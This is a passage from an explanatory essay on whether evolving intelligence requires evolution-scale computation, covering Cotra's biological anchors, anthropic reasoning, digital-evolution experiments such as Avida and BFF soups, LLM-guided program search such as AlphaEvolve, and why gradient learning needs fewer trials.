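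Cotra didn't think a machine could manage with 10^24 FLOP. The AI systems of 2020 needed far more experience than a person. The language model GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of the computer game StarCraft. Cotra also thought babies might be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that make learning faster. She therefore raised the median of the lifetime estimate to 10^27 FLOP. She then raised it to about 10^28, because companies could already afford the smallest amounts in her distribution and would probably have built a transformative system if they were enough.

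The argument from slowness depends heavily on whether a machine's computation is compared with the lifetime figure of 10^24 or the evolution figure of 10^41. The lifetime figure is more relevant if the machine starts with a substitute for what a newborn inherits, and the evolution figure is more relevant if it has to find that inheritance for itself. Cotra doubted that either was the best guide. She gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast, but thought it about 90% likely that evolution's computation or less would be enough.

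### Costs outside the brain

Animals evolved in a world that already existed, but a simulation of evolution would have to compute at least part of that world. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objected that Cotra counts only the neurons. A program that simulates a Go player also has to keep track of the board, and a program that simulates evolution likewise has to work out what each animal sees and touches. Sempere did not know how large the error was. His example of a world that takes little computation was the computer game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. At the other extreme, he mentioned a supercomputer of 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second that forecasters planned to use for the atmosphere alone.

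Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10^14 square metres. If every patch of 10 by 10 metres had its own computer running something as demanding as Minecraft, the whole planet would require roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP per second. That is a quarter of what Cotra allows for brains and would barely change her total. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed its own simulation as demanding as Minecraft, the rate would be 5 × 10^32 FLOP per second and the total 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Simulating every molecule on Earth would require far more.

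Even if the total is large, the environment may take only a small share of it. A program could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, with nearly all of the computation going into the players. Shulman and Bostrom also thought it unlikely that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could directly reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving rather than fast reflexes or excellent eyesight. The disagreement is therefore about how simple a world can be and still produce general intelligence, which nobody knows. Using robots in the real world would remove the need to simulate it, but Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that robots operate in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

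Estimates may also omit chemistry inside the body. Cotra acknowledged that for very early animals with few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Yampolskiy estimated that evolving humans took closer to 10^50 operations if copying genes into RNA and building proteins count as computation. Cells do that work, but an engineer would have to simulate it only if a simulated brain couldn't develop without simulated cells.

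Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, distinguishes the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to imitate it. It collects the main criticisms of Cotra's estimate and checks the estimate against the energy available to life. Brains need energy to compute, and nearly all of that energy comes from the Sun. Ege Erdil had obtained 10^45 FLOP from a similar calculation, which assumed that computation used the least energy physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

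Ahuja and Schmidt's two results are both slightly below Cotra's 10^41. They present these as upper bounds, which is probably too strong. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP per second it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If all of it had powered brains of that efficiency for 10^16 seconds, they could have performed nearly 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's figures are more than a million times lower, so they can only be right if a very small share of the sunlight powered computation. That is plausible, because most sunlight never feeds an animal. But the result then depends on the estimate of that share, and it can't rule out a total somewhat above 10^41.

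### What an engineer could leave out

Even an accurate figure for natural evolution would overstate the computation needed to evolve intelligence on purpose, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Selection frequently worked against larger brains, which use more energy and often take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much of selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal.

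Someone running an evolutionary algorithm could avoid much of this computation. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a series of steadily harder intelligence tests, which would reward small improvements and help the population get past dead ends. A good test might also need far fewer operations than an animal's whole life. Cotra adds that natural populations are as large as their habitats allow, and nobody chose their size to save computation. Natural fitness is also a noisy measure, since a clever animal can die in an accident. A designed test could measure the desired ability with much less noise.

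These savings could be very large, but no one has a good way of estimating them. Shulman and Bostrom write that they might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that the argument for evolving AI might require as many as 30. Evolution's inefficiency is therefore a good reason to treat 10^41 as a loose upper bound, but it doesn't show that a more efficient search would be feasible.

The limit on information from Hledík and colleagues would allow selection to fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity with as few as 10^10 individuals. Simulating 10^10 human lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP each would take 10^34 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude less than Cotra's total of 10^41. Real selection is less efficient than the limit, and nobody knows how many bits a brain requires, so 10^34 FLOP is not an estimate of what an engineer would need. The comparison does show that most of the operations in Cotra's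 total need not have contributed any information to the human genome.

Programs trained by other means also suggest that evolution's computation is a poor measure of how difficult it is to produce machine intelligence. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 FLOP. By Cotra's figures, animal brains together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. Cotra points out that if machines needed as much computation as evolution used, a program with so little training should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons. AlphaStar plays StarCraft as well as very strong human players. But it plays only that game, and a worm can do things it cannot, such as finding food and a mate in the soil.

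### Baum's compact program

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum gives a reason to think that most of the computation evolution used was needed. He describes the mind as a program that evolution produced and stored in compact form in DNA, and he thinks the program works in new situations because it is so compact. A short program that copes with a huge range of experience can't list every right response, so it must use real regularities in the world. Finding such a program is a very hard computational problem, and in Baum's view evolution solved it by an immense amount of search. A child learns quickly because its genes already contain the results of that search. Engineers who wanted to write an equally good program without those results would have to solve the same hard problem.

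Baum did not think evolution searched blindly. Shulman and Bostrom report his very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, far too few to have tried every possible genome. He also argued that some of the progress relevant to AI came before nervous systems, when the genome became organised in a way that made later improvements easier to find. If that is right, estimates that start with the first neurons leave out a valuable part of the search.

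Shane Legg, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite for the opposing view, thought that because nervous systems evolved so recently, people could repeat the relevant progress in much less time and with much less computation. Baum's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise, because a program can be compact without being hard to find, and results about the hardest cases don't show that intelligence is one of them. Engineers could use any program that does the job, and one longer than the program evolution found may be much easier to find.

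Cotra's genome anchor comes close to estimating how much computation Baum's idea would require. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and she supposed that a transformative system might have about that many parameters, which would develop into something that runs like a brain. She also supposed that each training example would last between one and 32 years of simulated experience. Her median estimate was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, seven or eight orders of magnitude less than her figure for evolution. On these assumptions, a small program takes less computation to train because it has fewer parameters to learn.

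But Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a genome-like program of this kind. Ordinary neural networks perform roughly 1 to 100 operations per weight at each step, whereas this program would have to perform millions. Researchers would first need to understand how genes specify a brain, or invent something equally efficient. She also doubted that existing training methods could search such a compact space well. Her doubts support part of Baum's claim, that the short program is hard to find, but they do not show that finding it takes anything like evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

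### Whether Earth was lucky

The figure of 10^41 is for one planet where evolution produced intelligence. If most planets with life never produce it, a faithful copy of Earth's history would probably fail too, and an engineer would have to run many copies. If each run succeeds with probability p, getting one success takes 1/p runs on average.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence about p. Everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1,000. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

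Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and they mainly discuss two rules. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. According to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's own existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

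Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. If you add SIA, you start out thinking tails is a hundred times more likely than heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then makes heads and tails equally likely.

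Under SSA, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because every intelligent observer would find that it had evolved either way. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, because that would produce nearly 10^1,000 times as many planets with observers like us as the hard case would. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA would still be practically certain that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve.

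SIA settles a question in biology with almost no biological evidence, which is odd for a rule about observers. It also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if that had any prior chance of being true. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find such consequences objectionable. Those people have to rely on evidence from details of evolution that our existence did not guarantee.

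Complex behaviour evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately from our ancestors. Our existence required intelligence to evolve in our line but not in theirs, so their abilities suggest that evolving such abilities was not extremely improbable.

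Shulman and Bostrom were more careful than *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which describes these animals as unbiased evidence. The brains of octopuses and crows may work in ways that could never lead to human-level intelligence. All of these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, which may have had a rare feature that made later intelligence possible. These animals also don't show that the final stage from their abilities to ours was easy.

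The timing of evolution provides more evidence, but it is mixed. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we have no reason to expect the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to match the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared earlier in Earth's history. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that intelligence is therefore rare.

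The same reasoning limits how many hard steps there can have been. Suppose that n steps had to happen in order, and that each would normally take longer than Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. If n is large, most planets that complete the steps will do so near the end of the available time. Earth had about 1.1 billion years left when humans appeared, so about 80% of its habitable time had passed. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or about 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With 50 steps, only about one in 70,000 would have. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

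If Earth was lucky, much of its luck may therefore have come before the first nervous systems, for instance in the origin of life or of complex cells. That luck would not increase the computation needed for a simulation that starts with working neurons. Luck in the evolution of brains would, but octopuses and crows are evidence against a great deal of it. Ahuja and Schmidt's survey includes Erdil's allowance of up to six orders of magnitude for this effect, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47.

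A simulation could also get past hard steps with less computation by running longer instead of restarting, since it would not have to stop when the sun grew too hot. Suppose there are three hard steps and the chance of completing them in one Earth history is one in a million. A million separate runs would increase the computation by six orders of magnitude. By the t^n rule, a single run 100 times longer would raise the chance by a factor of about 100^3, or a million, while increasing the computation by only two orders of magnitude.

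### The gap to present training runs

The third premise of the argument from slowness is that the required number of trials is too large to run in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment of Cotra's forecast, puts the training of GPT-3 in 2020 at about 10^23 FLOP. It also gives a growth rate of 3.6 times a year for the computation in the largest training runs, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. Six years of growth at that rate gives 10^23 × 3.6^6, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for 2026. This figure is extrapolated rather than measured from a particular system, but it is accurate enough to compare with a number as uncertain as 10^41.

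A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 200 times as much computation as Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. All animal brains together perform that much in about 20 seconds, and evolution's total is about 5 × 10^14 times larger, a gap of 14.7 orders of magnitude. Growth by a factor of 3.6 a year would close 0.56 of an order of magnitude annually, so closing the gap would take 14.7 / 0.56, or about 26 years. Reaching 4 × 10^51 FLOP, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, would take about 45 years.

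Better algorithms could shorten the wait by getting more out of the same hardware. Astral Codex Ten gives the combined growth of computation and algorithmic efficiency as 10.7 times a year, or just over one order of magnitude. At that rate, the gap would close in about 14 years. But the efficiency gains come from training neural networks and probably would not carry over to a simulation of evolution.

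These numbers aren't forecasts, because growth can't continue at the same rate for that long without extraordinary changes in technology. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules. Finishing within a year would require about 3 × 10^21 watts, nearly 20,000 times the power Earth receives from the sun. Even chips as efficient as a human brain would need several hundred times the power Earth receives. If the estimate of 10^41 is roughly right, repeating all of animal evolution is out of reach and will remain so without hardware far more efficient than brains or a far longer run.

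Cotra forecast transformative AI in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten says now looks about twenty years too late. The main error was underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Each year, Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient, but Epoch AI's data imply that they became about three times as efficient. John Crox compared the predictions with those data in 2025. When he put the data into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, he got a date of 2030.

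This correction does not alter the estimate for evolution, because it changes how fast AI developers approach a given amount of computation, not how much animal brains performed. (Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's evolution figure as 10^45 FLOP, but her report has 10^41.) The evolution estimate also had little influence on the forecast, which barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on the human brain.

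The reassessment matters more for the premise that a machine would need about as many trials as evolution did. Astral Codex Ten predicts human-level AI long before anyone can afford 10^41 FLOP. If that happens, the premise is false for the methods used to build that AI. It could still be true of a process that starts from random instructions, because current systems start with designed architectures and vast amounts of human writing, and learn by gradient descent.

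## What evolution in computers has produced

Researchers have been evolving computer programs since the 1950s, using far less computation than the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate. Most of these experiments tested between a few hundred thousand and a few hundred billion short programs. Success depended less on the number of programs tested than on what people built into the starting point and whether small changes to a program could bring partial success. Evolutionary algorithms have also tuned the weights of neural networks and, in a system called AutoML-Zero, searched for learning rules. But the experiments with short programs come closest to starting from random instructions.

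### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1957 Richard Friedberg, a medical student spending the summer at IBM, tried to make a computer find its own programs. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman. A "learner" supplied programs for Herman, and a "teacher" checked the results.

A program for Herman had 64 instructions, random at first. One task was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and store the answer in a particular place in memory. Friedberg's learner tried many programs and, at each of the 64 positions, favoured the instruction that had most often been present when a program succeeded. It therefore selected single instructions rather than whole programs. On one of the simplest tasks, the learner failed several hundred thousand times before its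 first success.

Marvin Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the learner took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance, meaning a search that generates a new random program each time. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, modified the procedure and gave the machine some useful instructions to begin with, after which it was only a little worse than chance. Machines that scored instructions did better than machines that didn't, which they took as evidence that scoring can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed, because he thought each modification had only made the search more random, and therefore more like chance.

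Minsky gave two reasons for the failure. The first, which he called the mesa phenomenon after the flat-topped hills, was that changing one instruction usually has either no effect on a program's success or a large one. The search landscape is therefore mostly flat, and a search that changes one instruction at a time keeps testing programs that fail in nearly the same way, whereas picking a new program at random at least tests something different. The second was credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a program contributed to its success. An instruction that copies a result to the right place is useful only if earlier instructions have computed that result. The same instruction may overwrite a correct answer in another program, so its individual score means little.

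Friedberg and colleagues succeeded when they split a problem into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty, without scoring instructions. Splitting a problem can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If each of two independent parts takes 300,000 random trials, solving them one after the other takes 600,000. Finding a program that happens to do both at once takes 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion.

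Friedberg thought he was as far from his final goal as the first person who noticed that paper sticks to a comb was from discovering radio. Minsky concluded that a learning system could not reach very hard problems without a graded series of easier ones. The only alternatives he saw were to give the machine advanced resources at the start or to rely on "fantastic exploratory processes" found perhaps only in the history of life. On this view, the argument from slowness works only if engineers can provide neither graded problems nor advanced resources at the start.

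Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh gave selection an easier task in *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966). They evolved finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and respond to each incoming symbol by producing an output and moving to another state. The machines had to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Random mutations added or removed a state, or changed an output or a transition, and the better predictors survived. Selection could preserve partial improvements because a machine that predicted six symbols out of ten scored higher than one that predicted five. But the evolved machines were small and performed narrow tasks, and people chose both the tasks and the scoring.

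### Avida and the need for stepping stones

The clearest experiment on partial success used Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 made it copy itself and 35 did nothing. Mutations could insert or delete instructions, or replace any instruction with one of 26 kinds. Only one kind was a logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1.

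Programs earned extra processing time by carrying out any of nine logical functions. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they agree. It requires at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Each population ran for about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed, and tested 12 million different genomes on average. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it, even though these populations tested more genomes, 21.5 million on average.

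No particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers removed the rewards for one or two of them, in 36 different combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Each simpler function was useful by itself and supplied code that later functions could use. In one population the researchers examined closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, after selection had built up most of the other parts because they performed simpler functions.

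Not every step toward EQU increased fitness. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, it lost that ability. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Evolution can therefore get past a small drop in fitness if a variant with a harmful mutation survives long enough to acquire the next one it needs.

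Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the functions that lead to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features should evolve only where simpler ones are useful. That is a good reply for biology, but it is less help to an engineer who wants to evolve intelligence, because the researchers knew which simple functions to reward and nobody has such a list for a human-level mind. Avida also didn't reward any logical function beyond EQU, the hardest task, so most of the pressure to evolve anything more complex disappeared once EQU had evolved.

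### Self-replicating programs from random code

The ancestor programs in Avida and in Tierra, an earlier system, could already copy themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Thomas Ray's hand-written ancestor in Tierra diversified into forms that included parasites. A process that begins with random instructions would have to find self-replication first, and that too might take impractically long.

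Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested this with a "soup" of 131,072 random 64-byte programs. The programs were in BFF, a minimal language in which only 10 of the 256 byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one program, ran it for a limited number of steps and cut it in half again. Instructions could overwrite any part of the joined code, so a program could change itself or its partner. The researchers did not reward any behaviour, but a program that copied itself over its partner would leave two copies behind.

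In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 soups of random programs within 16,000 epochs, or about 10^9 interactions per run. The researchers attributed this mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other, because replicators arose about as often without random background mutation. At most 1 or 2% of the soups seem to have contained a replicator from the start. Replicators took over in only three of 1,000 runs stopped after 128 epochs, compared with 22% of such runs when the researchers planted replicators.

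In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team at Google, challenged the idea that interaction is a powerful way to search. They built a detector that runs a program through five successive copies with random partners and checks how much of it survives. This let them record when the first replicator appeared, whether or not it later took over. They then compared the soup with simple random sampling, in which every program is new.

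| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup needed about a sixth as many programs as uniform sampling, but a well-chosen mix of random bytes needed only about a fiftieth as many as the soup. (Knierim and colleagues put the second advantage at about 25 times, but their program counts give 53.) The value 64 helps because the programs are 64 bytes long, so a program can use it to line up its read position with the matching position in its partner. Whoever chooses the mix supplies knowledge of how the system works, and with the best mix that knowledge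 cut the number of trials by a factor of about 300 compared with uniform bytes.

The low numbers also reflect how simple replication is in BFF. One success in 29 million is slightly less likely than guessing three particular bytes (1 in 256^3, or about 1 in 17 million). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no replicators in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write had 60 bytes, and a modified version of the language allowed one of 25. If all 25 bytes had to be right, a blind search would need about 256^25, or 10^60, trials. Some bytes can probably vary, so the true number is lower, but replicators didn't appear in the modified language either. Producing a replicator can therefore take a hundred thousand trials or be infeasible, depending on the language people choose.

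Programs that can copy themselves are still far from solving problems. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined the two. They filled a soup with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the soup into 32 niches and gave each a polynomial to compute, such as a quadratic or a cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to multiply using loops. Programs that gave the right answer for three test inputs were more likely to interact with others, but they still had to copy themselves.

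Over a million epochs, or up to 5 × 10^11 program tests, programs evolved that could both replicate and compute. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. More compact replicators later took over and left room for other code. In a version where the computer did the copying, programs solved more of the harder tasks. Engineers who want problem-solving programs therefore have good reason to build in reproduction.

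Contact between niches made the biggest difference to the harder tasks. Fully isolated niches solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. Cicala and colleagues then gave the entire population a single task. These populations had 32 times as many programs as one niche, but they solved at most 15 of the easiest tasks. Partial credit for near misses did not significantly help. When 5% of interactions joined programs from anywhere in the soup, solutions to easy tasks spread into niches with harder ones, and the soup solved quadratics and cubics. When 50% of interactions did so, solutions to harder tasks evolved less often.

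The stepping stones were less obvious here than in Avida. When the researchers gave the whole population one task at a time, from easiest to hardest, it did poorly on quadratics and cubics. It did much better when the order followed the ancestry of earlier solutions. People had still supplied all 32 tasks, but the population found useful routes between them that ordering by difficulty left out.

### Why runs stop producing anything new

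Biological evolution has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Open-ended evolution is any process that keeps producing new kinds of things in this way, without settling into a final state or endlessly varying what it already has. Researchers in artificial life have long wanted to reproduce it in a computer, but their runs usually produce a burst of novelty and then little more.

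Evolution in computers has produced limited results partly because people build small worlds for it. Avida's list of rewards ended with EQU. Cicala and colleagues attributed the ceiling on their results partly to the 32-byte limit, because a program that needs 40 bytes cannot exist there however long the run continues. They also noted that their programs had no way to work together on a task. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that BFF has a fixed interpreter, which determines what each byte does. Evolution in BFF can therefore change the programs but not the rules for reading them.

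Loss of variety is another cause. A successful replicator overwrites its neighbours, including code that might have evolved into something different. Selection for one difficult goal has a similar effect, because it discards programs that are no closer to the goal but contain something a later solution would need. Cicala and colleagues relate the failure of their single-task populations to what Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call the objective paradox, in which directly rewarding progress toward a distant goal can prevent a search from reaching it.

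An open-ended system would need room for larger programs and ways of combining existing parts into them. It would also need to protect lines of development from each other without isolating them completely, as the partly connected niches did. The hardest requirement is probably a continuing supply of new challenges that are neither trivial nor hopeless. In nature, organisms create these for each other. A faster predator, for example, is a new problem for its prey. Tierra's parasites did something similar on a small scale. No one has shown that these conditions are sufficient. On the hard landscapes Kaznatcheev described, fitness can keep rising indefinitely, but the gains could be ever smaller refinements that produce no new ability.

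These failures complicate the claim that evolution is too *slow*. Faster hardware would help a process that would reach intelligence after 10^41 operations, but a process that has stopped producing anything new needs a different design. It therefore makes little sense to extrapolate from the number of trials in an Avida run to the number needed for a mind.

### Language models that propose the changes

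The experiments described so far used random mutations. Turing had hoped that an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could think of a change to fix it. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, which are trained on a great deal of program code, for part of that job. Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early example, and its successor AlphaEvolve appeared in 2025.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a population of programs that improves through variation and selection, with a language model as the source of variation. Before a run, the user supplies a description of the problem, a working but usually simple program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, one cycle then goes as follows:

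1. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and combines them with instructions to make a prompt.
2. The language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the code.
3. The computer compiles the changed program and runs it.
4. The evaluator checks whether the program is correct and gives it a score.
5. AlphaEvolve ranks the results and adds the best correct programs to the database, where later cycles can build on them.

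Suppose the task is to schedule jobs on a group of computers. The starting program might run jobs in the order they arrive, and the evaluator might measure how long the computers stand idle. The model could then write a version that places the largest jobs first. If idle time falls, that version enters the database, and a later one may add a rule for fitting small jobs into the gaps.

AlphaEvolve also has to preserve variety. It can divide the database into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, much like the niches of Cicala and colleagues. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each type. A short program can then survive alongside a longer one that scores better, and may later be the more useful starting point.

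AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists results in scheduling for data centres, designing hardware circuits and improving compiler-generated code. Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain problems.

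AlphaEvolve's developers reported that it needed thousands of proposals from a language model, where FunSearch had used millions. A language model saves trials because it can make a large, coordinated change that still has a good chance of working. Suppose an improvement requires a loop of ten particular instructions in order, each from a set of 26, and has no value until all ten are in place. Random guessing would need about 26^10, or 1.4 × 10^14, trials. A model trained on many similar loops may write the whole loop on the first try, whereas Friedberg's one-instruction changes would have brought no improvement until the loop was complete. The model can also read the failing program and identify the likely fault, which partly solves the credit assignment problem.

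However, each trial takes far more computation. A model with 10^11 weights performs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each word or word fragment it writes. A proposal of 1,000 fragments would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 5,000 such proposals would take 10^18. An entire Avida run executed only about 10^10 simple instructions. Even 10^18 FLOP is tiny compared with any estimate for natural evolution, but it excludes the computation used to train the model.

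The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, applied the same approach to a program that writes software. Its name refers to a theoretical machine that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. They began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each cycle, the system chose an agent from an archive, had it examine records of its failures and change its own code, and tested the new version on programming problems. Working versions joined the archive even if they scored lower than the best so far, because they could still lead to better agents later.

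After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. The changes included better tools for editing files and ways to compare several attempted solutions. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the agents were improving how they used the model. How far they can improve this way depends on the model and on whether the tests measure what people want.

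Several later systems follow AlphaEvolve's design, including EvoX and CodeEvolve, both cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses islands and can run on models with publicly available weights. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With the same budgets, it also did better than the open systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. The comparison with AlphaEvolve shows that other groups can get comparable results without access to a closed model, but because it relied on published scores, it does not show which system searches more efficiently.

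None of these systems starts from scratch. Each begins with a user's program that already runs and an evaluator that defines success precisely enough for a computer to check. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The largest contribution is the language model, which engineers trained with gradients rather than evolution, and which carries over patterns from an enormous body of code that people wrote. These systems are evidence against the premise that no head start is available, but they provide little evidence about how many trials a search without one would need.

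## Why learning with gradients needs fewer trials than selection

Selection compares candidates only by their overall scores. A gradient shows which way to change each weight in a neural network to reduce the error, and how strongly the error depends on that weight. A learner can therefore improve millions of weights after one attempt, while selection has to wait for a mutation that happens to help. This is the main reason to doubt that a machine would need about as many trials as evolution did, although the advantage shrinks when useful feedback is rare.

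### Computing every derivative at once

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to test one weight at a time. A program measures the network's error, raises one weight slightly, and measures the error again. The change in error divided by the change in the weight approximates the derivative for that weight. For a network with n weights, this method takes n + 1 evaluations.

Backpropagation finds all n derivatives by working backwards from the error. Suppose an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5, giving 1, and then by a weight of 3, giving an output of 3. The correct output is 5, so the error, measured as the squared difference, is 4.

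1. The error changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 per unit of output.
2. The second weight multiplies a value of 1, so its derivative is −4 × 1 = −4.
3. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, and the second weight then triples the result, so its derivative is −4 × 3 × 2 = −24.

Raising either weight reduces the error, and raising the first has six times the effect. Increasing the first weight from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the error from 4 to about 3.976, which matches its derivative. Both derivatives use the −4 from the first step. In a large network, each intermediate result like this is reused for a great many weights, which is why the method takes little computation.

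*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations for a layer with N inputs and N outputs, which has N² weights. Running the layer takes N² multiplications, each followed by an addition. Working backwards through it takes another N² to pass the error to the previous layer and N² to calculate the derivatives for the weights. The total is 3N², three times as many as running the layer alone, whatever its size.

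For a network with 1,000 weights, backpropagation takes about 3,000 multiply-and-add operations. Testing the weights one at a time takes 1,001 evaluations of 1,000 operations each, or about a million, more than 300 times as many. With a billion weights, the ratio is more than 300 million. For a network that size, a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second could in principle finish backpropagation in 6 microseconds, while testing each weight would take 33 minutes. Training repeats this computation many thousands of times.

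An evolutionary algorithm would mutate many weights together, but most random changes barely help. A random change to n weights typically gains or loses about 1/√n as much as a gradient step of the same small length, or about 3% as much for 1,000 weights. Picking the best of 100 random changes raises the gain to about 8%, but takes 100 evaluations instead of the gradient step's three. With a billion weights, the best of 100 gains less than 0.01% as much as the gradient step.

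### Evolution strategies

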